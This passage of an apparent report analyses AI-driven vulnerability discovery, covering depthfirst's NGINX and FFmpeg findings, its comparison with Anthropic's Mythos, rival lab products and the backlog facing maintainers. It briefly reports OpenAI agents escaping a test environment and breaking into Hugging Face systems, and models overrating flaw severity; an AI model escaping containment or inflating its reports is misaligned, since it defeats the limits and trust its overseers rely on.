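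depthfirst knew of no attacks using the NGINX flaw on the day of disclosure, but the security firm VulnCheck confirmed some within days, according to Daily Security Review's *NGINX CVE-2026-42945 Under Active Exploitation After F5 Patch Drop*. About 5.7 million servers on the internet were running versions that might be vulnerable, though far fewer had the necessary settings. GCVE's entry includes a third party's report of successful exploitation, dated 19 May, with a stated confidence of 70%. At that point CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. None of these accounts establishes that an attacker did more than crash a server, and a University of Hong Kong warning, HKU ITS's *NGINX CVE-2026-42945 Exploited in the Wild, Causing Worker Crashes and Possible RCE*, describes anything worse only as a possibility.

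depthfirst published its demonstration program on the same day as the patch, so administrators had no time to update first. Skilled attackers can often work out a flaw from the patch itself, but a working program saves them the effort. The company could have waited a few weeks.

depthfirst's summary credits the discovery to its platform alone, while F5 thanks a depthfirst employee. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42945* (2026) reproduces the official record, which names Zhenpeng (Leo) Lin of depthfirst as the finder. These credits are compatible because a person chose the target, started the scan, reviewed the results and reported them, while the system found the errors, explained their causes and wrote an input that demonstrated each one. Researchers then spent part of the next two weeks showing that the worst error could lead to more than a crash. The system's work was more valuable than the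 people's for a customer who only needs to know what to fix.

Other AI-assisted searches also found flaws in NGINX. Calif (2026), a security firm working with Anthropic's Claude, reported a different flaw on 10 March, and F5 fixed it on 24 March. Less than four weeks later, depthfirst's scan found four more.

### FFmpeg

FFmpeg converts and plays video and audio inside browsers, streaming services and many other programs. It has about 1.5 million lines of code, and few projects have had more testing. Google (2014) reported that it had fuzzed FFmpeg for more than two years, on up to 2,000 processor cores, leading to over a thousand fixes. More recently, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found 13 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, and Anthropic searched it for vulnerabilities with Mythos.

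On 12 May 2026, depthfirst announced 12 more memory errors in FFmpeg, along with an offer of credits to open-source projects. Its platform had found and verified the errors and written patches, which FFmpeg's maintainers applied. This is a stronger result than a confirmed report, because the maintainers accepted the system's repairs as well as its findings. The company withheld the details until FFmpeg was ready to disclose them.

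In June, depthfirst raised the total to 21 in *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's supplier doesn't yet know about. The 21 appear to include the original 12, since depthfirst gives the figure as a total and puts the cost at about $1,000 for both counts.

VPNCentral's *21 FFmpeg zero-days expose media systems to remote code execution risk* lists nine flaws that had CVE numbers. All nine are overflows, in which the program writes more data than it has room for or a calculation produces a number too large to store. The list gives no severity scores. One flaw dates from 2003 and another from 2010, but two entered the code in 2025, too late for most of FFmpeg's years of testing to catch them.

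The most serious flaw that depthfirst described had no CVE number in that list. It is in the code that receives AV1 video streams, and it matters most for services that automatically open streams from strangers. depthfirst's staff showed that a malicious stream could exploit it to redirect what the program does. This code is also fairly new, with a 2024 copyright notice in the file that contains the flaw, FFmpeg's *rtpdec av1* (2024). VPNCentral found no confirmed attacks using any of the 21.

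### The comparison with Mythos

depthfirst presented the FFmpeg result as a comparison with Anthropic. In its May announcement, depthfirst wrote that the 12 flaws "remained after" several hundred scans with Mythos, and that it had spent $1,000 to find them against Anthropic's $10,000. Forbes went a step further and wrote in a headline that Mythos had missed them.

The figures for Anthropic are accurate. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos over FFmpeg several hundred times for roughly $10,000. They describe in detail one flaw, an error in the H.264 video format that became exploitable in 2010, and say Mythos found several other important ones. Three had been fixed in FFmpeg 8.1 by 7 April, and "many more" were still going through private disclosure.

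Most or all of depthfirst's FFmpeg flaws were probably already in the code when Anthropic scanned it with Mythos, although the two companies may have scanned different versions, since neither announcement gives a version number. Anthropic did its scans in the weeks before 7 April 2026, and every flaw in VPNCentral's list with a known date was in the code by July 2025. The AV1 file also predates July 2025.

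Whether Mythos looked in the right places is much less clear. Anthropic's simple harness had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then started each run on a different file, beginning with the most promising. Several hundred runs would therefore start from several hundred files at most, while FFmpeg would have 3,000 files if they averaged 500 lines each. An agent can read beyond its starting file, but Mythos may have read little or none of the code in many parts of FFmpeg. Flaws in those parts could have remained after the scans because Mythos hadn't examined the code closely, rather than because it failed to recognize them.

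Mythos may also have found some of the same flaws. Only Anthropic and FFmpeg knew what the "many more" flaws under embargo were. Anthropic's later entry, *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6*, describes an FFmpeg flaw in an audio format that the April article did not mention. depthfirst could say that its 12 flaws were still unrepaired, but it would have needed Anthropic's private list to say that Mythos had missed them.

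The comparison also favors whichever system goes second. Suppose FFmpeg had 200 flaws and two equally good systems each found 50 of them at random. The second system would find about 37 that the first had missed, and its owner could present them as proof that it was better. The first system would also have found about 37 that the second missed, but nobody would have counted those. In June, depthfirst did ask the right question, which is whether its agents could rediscover what Big Sleep and Mythos had found, but the totals of 12 and 21 don't measure that because they include only new flaws.

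The cost comparison has the same gap, because the number of flaws Mythos found for its $10,000 is not public. depthfirst spent about $48 on computing for each of its 21 flaws, and Mythos would have had to find about 210 to match that rate. It may well have found fewer, in which case depthfirst's search was cheaper per flaw, but the saving per flaw would be tenfold only if Mythos found about 21.

Some of the saving probably also came from the models. depthfirst had no access to Mythos and used what it calls previous-generation models, which usually cost less to run. Neither company's figure includes salaries or the cost of building its system, and depthfirst presumably put far more work into its harness than Anthropic put into a one-paragraph instruction.

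A narrower version of depthfirst's claim holds up well. With older models and a modest budget, its system found real flaws in code that Google and Anthropic had recently searched. Like the CyberGym results, this supports the company's view that the harness matters a great deal. It doesn't show that the system would beat Mythos in a fair comparison, which would require both to search the same version of the code on the same budget, with all their findings published.

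### Misses, false alarms and empty scans

In the May press release, depthfirst also says its platform had found vulnerabilities that year in projects including the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome browser and the Apache web server. It gives no CVE numbers, severities or counts for these, so readers can't tell whether the bugs were minor or serious. It also says maintainers were still reviewing some of its findings. Until depthfirst connects these finds to public records, they are much weaker evidence than the ones in NGINX and FFmpeg.

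A list of confirmed finds does not show how many flaws the system missed, but flaws that other people found give some idea. The NGINX release that fixed depthfirst's four flaws also fixed two others, according to the release notes that Coopersmith quotes. One let an attacker insert requests, and the other let an attacker fake an address. Neither was a memory error, so neither can have been the fifth issue that depthfirst reported. A system built to look for memory errors may not look for flaws like these, but a customer would still want to know about them.

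Others have also kept finding flaws in FFmpeg. In June, the software company JFrog's *PixelSmash critical FFmpeg vulnerability turns media files into weapons* disclosed a critical one and showed that it could be used to take over a media server. In August, two more turned up in the code that sends AV1 streams, next to the file where depthfirst had found its most serious flaw. VulnCheck's *FFmpeg Out-of-Bounds Read in AV1 RTP Packetizer via rtpenc_av1.c* and *FFmpeg Integer Narrowing Conversion OOB Memory Access in AV1 RTP Packetizer* credit both to Joshua Rogers of the security firm AISLE and rate them medium severity. If these errors were already in FFmpeg in the spring, depthfirst's agents either missed them or did not get that far. No tool finds everything, so this isn't a mark against depthfirst in particular, but it would be a mistake to assume that scans by Mythos and then depthfirst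 had left FFmpeg free of flaws.

Comparing the flaws found by two searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one system finds 20 flaws, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second system found half of the first system's flaws, which suggests that its 30 are about half of the total, or 60 flaws in all. Together the systems found 40 different flaws, so about 20 are left. This method assumes that the searches are independent. Two AI agents probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true number left would be higher. depthfirst, Google and Anthropic could make this calculation for FFmpeg once their disclosures are complete.

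False positives are also hard to judge from published finds. NGINX confirmed four of five reports, but a person had reviewed them first, and five are too few to estimate precision. In FFmpeg, the system confirmed each flaw by running the program on an input that triggered it, which works very well for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic sent Firefox 112 reports based on such tests and all were correct. Those reports came from Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos. Several companies can therefore achieve a clean record on C code, but that record is little help in estimating how many false alarms a customer would get from a search for flaws that cause no crash, like the one in the invoice page.

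In May, depthfirst listed 14 projects that it was examining on its own initiative, including Linux, the database SQLite, and curl, a tool for transferring data. Of these, only Linux also appears in the same announcement's list of projects in which depthfirst had found flaws. The other 13 scans may have been unfinished, or their results may have been under embargo. Some may have found nothing, which could mean that the code was sound or that the agents missed flaws.

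Scans that find nothing raise the average cost of each flaw found. If depthfirst had spent $1,000 on each of ten projects and found flaws only in FFmpeg, its 21 flaws would have cost $10,000, or about $476 each. Carlini and colleagues account for this when describing their search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw there cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. depthfirst could do the same by publishing the number of projects it has scanned and the total it has spent on them.

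## Can a small company compete with the AI laboratories in finding flaws?

When depthfirst announced its Series A in January 2026, the laboratories that train frontier models had barely begun to sell security products. By autumn, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered agents that find flaws in a customer's code and propose fixes. Small companies still find serious flaws in software that the laboratories have already searched. But finding flaws is getting cheaper for everyone, and many specialists pay to use models from the laboratories they compete with.

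### What the laboratories offer

Big Sleep, the agent that found 13 flaws in FFmpeg, is a Google research project. Google credits it with finding a critical flaw in the database SQLite and thwarting attempts to exploit the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*.

Google's product for customers is CodeMender, which Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced in *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities*. SecurityBrief reports that in six months of research it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google opened a preview to its cloud customers in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that CodeMender scans the code, builds a test attack, runs it in a sandbox the customer controls, and writes a patch for a developer to approve. Google reserves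 the version that runs on its security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for a few governments and trusted partners.

OpenAI began with Aardvark, an agent it tested privately with a few customers in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but does not give the number of flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers. By then, its reports to open-source projects had led to fourteen CVEs, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*.

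OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, Codex Security had already scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also advertises 500,000 fixed findings, but software counted those automatically. In August, OpenAI split access for security work into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found a high-severity flaw in Chrome that Google has since fixed, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

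Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release because attackers could use it to find flaws. Instead it started Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. About 150 more joined in June.

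The partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in the first weeks. The figures for open-source software are better evidence because outsiders checked them. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, and 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical. Mythos therefore raised few false alarms in this sample but overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

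The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. The outside checks partly address his criticism by showing that most of the flaws exist, but they don't show that another model would have missed them.

Anthropic has since widened access. In August, it let companies on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that returns findings and suggested fixes but doesn't let users prompt the model. In October, it set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals and said it would move Glasswing's members to the highest one.

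### The specialists

AISLE is probably depthfirst's closest rival. Its founders are Ondrej Vlcek, who used to run the antivirus company Avast; Jaya Baloo, a former security chief at several companies; and Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher. In 2025 AISLE named Jeff Dean among its angel investors, and he has backed at least two other companies in this field, depthfirst and RunSybil. By June 2026, AISLE had found more than 225 flaws with CVE numbers, including all of OpenSSL's zero-days that January, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day*.

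The security firm Theori makes Xint. In *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough* (Leano, 2026), the company says that maintainers have accepted every critical flaw it reported, including flaws in Android, Linux and Apple's operating systems. XBOW specialises in attacking web applications, as a penetration tester would.

Corma, which raised $60 million in August, trains models to read logs, the records computers keep of their own activity, and to respond to attacks in progress. *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that its customers now respond to threats 94% faster. Corma competes with depthfirst for security budgets, but it doesn't look for flaws in code.

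Some tools are free. Vercel, which hosts websites, offers one called deepsec, and AISLE has published a small scanner called Nano Analyzer. Anthropic also gives a scanner to participating open-source projects.

| | Money | Who can use it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own budget | Cloud customers, in preview since July 2026 | 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects (2025) |
| OpenAI | $1 billion for subsidised access and support (September 2026) | ChatGPT customers; approved defenders for the security models | 14 CVEs (March 2026) |
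| Anthropic | $100 million in credits for Mythos (April 2026) | Enterprise customers for scans; vetted teams for direct use | 1,587 flaws confirmed out of 1,752 checked (May 2026) |
| depthfirst | $120 million raised (March 2026) | Business customers | 4 flaws confirmed in NGINX (April 2026); 21 announced in FFmpeg (June 2026) |
| AISLE | Angel investors (2025) | Businesses, including those with closed networks | More than 225 CVEs (June 2026) |
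| Xint | Part of Theori | Business customers | All critical reports accepted, by its own account (September 2026) |
| Corma | $60 million raised (August 2026) | Large companies | None in code, which it doesn't scan |

The last column is a poor league table. The companies count different things, and they searched different software for different lengths of time.

### The case for a specialist

The best evidence for the specialists is the flaws they find in code the laboratories have already checked. depthfirst found such flaws in FFmpeg, and AISLE's Jaya Baloo describes a similar case with curl in Bressers (2026), *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*. Shortly before a release, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, remarked that Mythos had found nothing in it. AISLE then scanned the code, and its reports led to eight CVEs.

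This shows that a clean result from Mythos doesn't mean the code has no flaws. It is weaker evidence that AISLE has the better system, because Stenberg's remark challenged people to find more and others joined in. Bressers recalls the tally rising from about eight to 46 in a week, though he and Baloo were both speaking from memory.

A specialist can also choose among different companies' models. Google's Clemens Viernickel acknowledges in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* that different models are strongest at different kinds of flaw. depthfirst can send a memory error to one company's model and a faulty permission check to another's. Google promised in July to add other companies' models to CodeMender before the end of the year, but Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists only versions of Gemini. If Google keeps its promise, the specialists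 will lose some of this advantage.

Choosing among models also lets a specialist charge less. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so a scan that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. The same scan would cost $2.10 at the prices depthfirst gave for gpt-oss-120b, the open model that dfs-mini1 is built on. A specialist could scan the code many times with the small model and still save money, if that model can find the flaws at all. The laboratories also sell cheap models, so it is often fairer to compare against those.

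Customers may care more about knowing the price in advance. Reports of subscription budgets running out in a single day are common, according to Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. Xint markets its predictable pricing as a remedy, but this moves the risk of heavy use to Xint. If a specialist charges $100,000 a year and expects to spend $30,000 on tokens, a customer who triples its use raises that spending to $90,000, leaving $10,000 for everything else. With a cheap model of its own, depthfirst would be better protected against this than a company that rents all its models.

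Some customers can't send their code to a laboratory under any terms, so the quality of Mythos doesn't matter to them. AISLE's Snapshot product runs entirely inside a customer's network, even one with no connection to the internet, which suits banks and defence contractors. CodeMender can work in an environment the customer manages, but it still sends some data to Google's servers.

The argument from training data is less convincing. depthfirst can learn from the reports that its customers accept or dismiss, and Mithani, its chief executive, says a security model needs specialised data, among other things. But OpenAI's Codex Security also collects feedback, and it covers far more code. depthfirst had a little over 20 customers in March, while OpenAI had scanned 30,000 codebases by June. OpenAI says it uses the feedback to adjust each project's threat model, but doesn't say whether it also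 trains models on that feedback. If it does, depthfirst would need better examples, because it couldn't match OpenAI's volume.

### The case against

General models are improving so quickly that a specialist company may lose its advantage before it can sell it. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the increase is still large. XBOW, which has no obvious reason to overpraise a potential rival's model, called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of web attacks.

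Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning. Corma's chief executive, Alon Pluda, similarly argues that models trained to write code and find bugs are naturally suited to attack, which he says is why defenders need a different kind of model for reading logs. This is uncomfortable for depthfirst, because its agents do the work that coding skill helps with most. When a laboratory improves its model for programmers, it probably also makes that model a stronger competitor to dfs-large1.

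Specialists can run the new model in their own harnesses, as they did on CyberGym. But every rival can use the same model on the same day, so a specialist keeps only the part of its lead that came from its harness.

The laboratories also sell to the same customers as depthfirst. A company that already pays for ChatGPT or Claude can try their security tools without choosing a new supplier, and Anthropic bills Mythos scans as ordinary usage. The laboratories' products have also become much like depthfirst's. Codex Security, for example, builds an editable threat model, tests suspected flaws in a sandbox, proposes patches and checks pull requests.

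A small company can't match the subsidies either. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants recipients to use within six months. That is more than eight times what depthfirst has raised in total. But the subsidies are for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and small banks, few of which resemble depthfirst's named customers.

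Leano writes for Xint that discovery has become "nearly commoditized" since Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February and Mythos in April, though Xint, as a competitor, has good reason to say the opposite. He says Xint's customers are receiving more reports of real flaws than they can handle. He argues that this has increased demand for Xint, because customers need help to confirm flaws, test live systems safely and make repairs.

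The evidence supports only part of this argument. Xint says that under 25% of its findings are false positives, while checks of Mythos's high and critical findings put the rate at 9.4%. The samples differ, so these figures don't prove that Mythos is more precise, but they don't support the claim that specialists are better at confirming flaws. The argument about safety is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bank that lets an agent attack its live website will want a supplier with experience of keeping agents within limits, and a specialist can build its whole business around that.

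depthfirst is in an awkward position here. The boldest claims in its advertising, such as eight times the real vulnerabilities and "many orders of magnitude higher recall", are about discovery, the part of the job that is losing value fastest. The 80% merge rate and the follow-up tests after each repair give customers a better reason to keep paying.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Security work often looks like an attack, so the laboratories' ordinary models refuse much of it. OpenAI measured this with requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal restrictions and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Ordinary code review needs such techniques far less, but for a company that proves flaws by attacking running software, the access tier may matter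 more than the harness.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. The process is more orderly now, and the rules are public in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A security firm first has to qualify for its own internal use. It then needs separate approval for every product or service in which it uses that access for customers. There are two routes:

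- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give customers only finished, reviewed results.
- In a constrained product, customers use the firm's software but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access, the lowest tier, and only if it may retain the data.

Anthropic isn't yet accepting products whose customers can prompt the model. This could be a problem for depthfirst, which lets customers write detection rules in plain English, because Anthropic might well count that as prompting. Depthfirst's agents both confirm suspected flaws, which Defense Access covers, and do authorised penetration testing, which belongs to the middle tier. Xint could not take the constrained-product route without breaking its promise that its model suppliers keep none of its customers' data.

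Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government can cut off access too. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version, Fable 5, the government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to both, according to a notice linked from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

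OpenAI's partner programme lets approved firms build its models into what they sell. In June, OpenAI displayed the logos of 28 partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and TrendAI, but not depthfirst, AISLE, XBOW or Xint. The programme has grown since, and by September partners were offering more than 35 products and services. depthfirst has joined the laboratories' trusted-access programmes for its benchmark tests, but this does not necessarily allow it to use the same models for customers.

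The laboratories have reasons to treat these firms well, because the firms bring them customers, pay for tokens, and can go to another laboratory if they lose access to one. No laboratory has kept a long lead so far. In June, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber beat the CyberGym score that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview eleven weeks earlier. depthfirst could also use its own models, although switching from the best rented model to dfs-large1 might lower its recall.

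Anthropic has indirectly invested in RunSybil, one of the specialists. Goldman reported that the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures, took part in RunSybil's $40 million round. Anthropic also competes with RunSybil and may be one of its suppliers.

### How investors and listed companies reacted

OpenAI released Codex Security on 6 March, and the first response was worry about the established firms. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) warned that the tool could reduce demand for their products. Later that month, Mithani said stock market investors were coming to the same view, but he gave no share prices, and he was announcing a funding round for a company that hopes to disrupt those firms.

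Several large listed companies chose to work with the laboratories. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco were launch partners in Project Glasswing and also joined OpenAI's programme. A Palo Alto engineer also supplied a testimonial for CodeMender. These companies already have the customers, so a better outside model gives them more to sell. This is bad news for a startup that hoped they would be slow to adopt AI.

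Private investors kept funding specialists after Mythos appeared. Horizon3, whose AI attacks a customer's own network to find weaknesses, raised $250 million in August at a $2 billion valuation, about three times its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network*). Hadrian, an Amsterdam company that also tests systems by attacking them, raised $40 million in October (Townsend, 2026, *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform*). Demand also seems to be rising. The Information's *'Nobody's Ready'* describes a corporate "spending spree" on security prompted by flaws that AI had found.

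The laboratories expect a share of that spending. Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its October filing with the US securities regulator, and OpenAI's finance chief expects it to become a "huge business" for the company within two years, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow*.

The funding rounds are encouraging for security startups in general but are weaker evidence about depthfirst, because none of the three companies depends mainly on finding flaws in source code, where the laboratories' products are strongest. Horizon3 and Hadrian attack running systems, and Corma reads logs. depthfirst's last announced round came one week before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it doesn't show how investors have judged the company since.

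## Can the people who maintain software keep up with the flaws being found?

depthfirst's case for its product assumes that finding flaws faster makes software safer. That is true only if somebody repairs the flaws and the people who run the software install the repairs. Someone has to check each report, write a patch, release it and persuade users to update, and work can pile up at every step.

If a project receives 40 valid reports a month and its maintainers repair 25, the backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 180 after a year. A flaw reported then would wait about seven months if the maintainers work in order of arrival. Anthropic describes a convention under which finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This project would start missing the 90-day deadline after five months. In practice, maintainers repair the dangerous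 flaws first, so some minor ones may never be repaired.

### How far repairs lag behind reports

Anthropic reports the flaws that Mythos and its other models find in open-source software, and its running totals (Anthropic, 2026) are the best public figures on a real queue of reported flaws. A post on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) preserves the totals from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
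|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over this period, and maintainers patched about 100 of them a month. These rates are rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

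Some of the unpatched reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check. Security firms had confirmed the other 1,862. But even if every patch had fixed one of those confirmed flaws, two thirds of them would still be unpatched.

In June, Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches. Anthropic had explained in May that most reports were recent, that some maintainers patch without announcing it, and that many are overloaded. The first explanation is now much weaker, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still be unpatched more than five months later.

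Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the firms it hires had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Of the confirmed flaws, 1,862 had been reported to a maintainer. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with a long queue therefore can't rely on Claude's rating to decide what to repair first.

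Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. Most of depthfirst's paying customers can also repair the code they write, but they still depend on volunteers for the open-source packages in their products.

The public catalogue of flaws is behind as well. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST says submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind. In April they stopped trying to clear the backlog and moved entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just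 not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Most of the growth came before agents were good at finding flaws, so AI is adding to an existing problem.

### Checking the reports

curl's lead developer describes two very different waves of AI reports in Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October. The early reports were confident, polite and false. One described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which had encouraged people to send them.

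The reports then came back in large numbers, and most of them were good, which in some ways made the work harder. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Agents are very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem, and several people running the same tools report the same flaw. Once curl's developers have confirmed a flaw, they usually fix it quickly.

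In an example Stenberg quotes from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and curl's reviews tend to take longer.

FFmpeg's developers have complained about reports of real but minor flaws. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025), one of its maintainers, counted 17 unresolved security flaws reported by Google's fuzzing service. He said Google's Big Sleep agent was now sending reports too, and that the steady stream was one reason a major release was late. A later dispute was over a flaw in the code for playing video from an old game, *Rebel Assault II*. The developers patched it quickly but objected that large companies were sending low-priority reports to volunteers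 without paying for the repairs, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*.

Some projects still receive false and careless submissions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey, which found that low-quality AI contributions affect the largest projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

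The people who find flaws can do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team can handle.

### What patches and evidence can save

Tools can now create much of what maintainers once had to create themselves. Stenberg says they can build inputs that reproduce a flaw, write tests and generate patches, although the reports curl receives still rarely include a fix. By contrast, FFmpeg's maintainers applied patches that depthfirst's platform had written.

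How much this helps depends on how maintainers divide their time between checking reports and repairing flaws. Suppose the maintainers in the earlier example have 100 hours a month and spend three hours checking each valid report and one hour repairing the flaw.

| | Reports handled per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 25 | 180 |
| Tools write every patch, and none needs review | 33 | 80 |
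| Good evidence halves the checking time | 40 | 0 |

A reliable proof of concept is more useful to this project than a perfect patch. Patches would be more useful to a project where checking reports is easy and fixing flaws is hard.

AI-written patches also need review, because many are wrong. Even the best agent on PatchBench failed about two tasks in five. depthfirst hasn't published the share of its open-source patches that maintainers rejected or had to rewrite, so its success in FFmpeg doesn't establish a general success rate.

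Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, argues that writing fixes was never the hard part. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), it says its Athena programme has taken in more than 40,000 findings since June and produced more than 2,000 patches, but that responsible disclosure is holding it up. The company planned to start with about 50 low-risk flaws to see what went wrong. Patches for about 5% of the findings are weak evidence that writing them is easy, but the plan to start with so few suggests that disclosure is difficult.

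### Between the patch and the user

A patch protects users only once it is in the version they run. Projects often maintain several released versions alongside the main code, and someone has to copy each fix into all of them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that reached the main code but not a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too, and the public fix shows them what is wrong.

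Chainguard found many flaws that developers had fixed in the newest version, sometimes years ago, without filing a CVE. Scanners therefore don't warn users of older versions. The developers usually won't patch those versions because the right fix is to upgrade.

The largest test of the whole process came in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them in August using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several other companies then spent two months preparing repairs in private. They nearly kept the flaws secret, but the process broke down at the end, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

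*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October, the day PHP released the patches. The security firm CrowdSec blocked an attempt at 10:37 UTC that day, nearly three and a half hours before the release.

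The damage so far seems smaller than many feared. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses attempting attacks in the first five days but saw no mass exploitation, because no public attack program worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. By the second week, the analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of a break-in through the flaws.

Many servers will stay exposed for a long time, though. The flaws affect every version since PHP 5.4, but the developers released no fix for versions 8.1 and older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Owners of those servers have to move to a newer version, which can break an old website. They also have other programs to update. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to a headline on Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). In the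 spring, patching 167 had been close to a record.

### Who gains from faster discovery?

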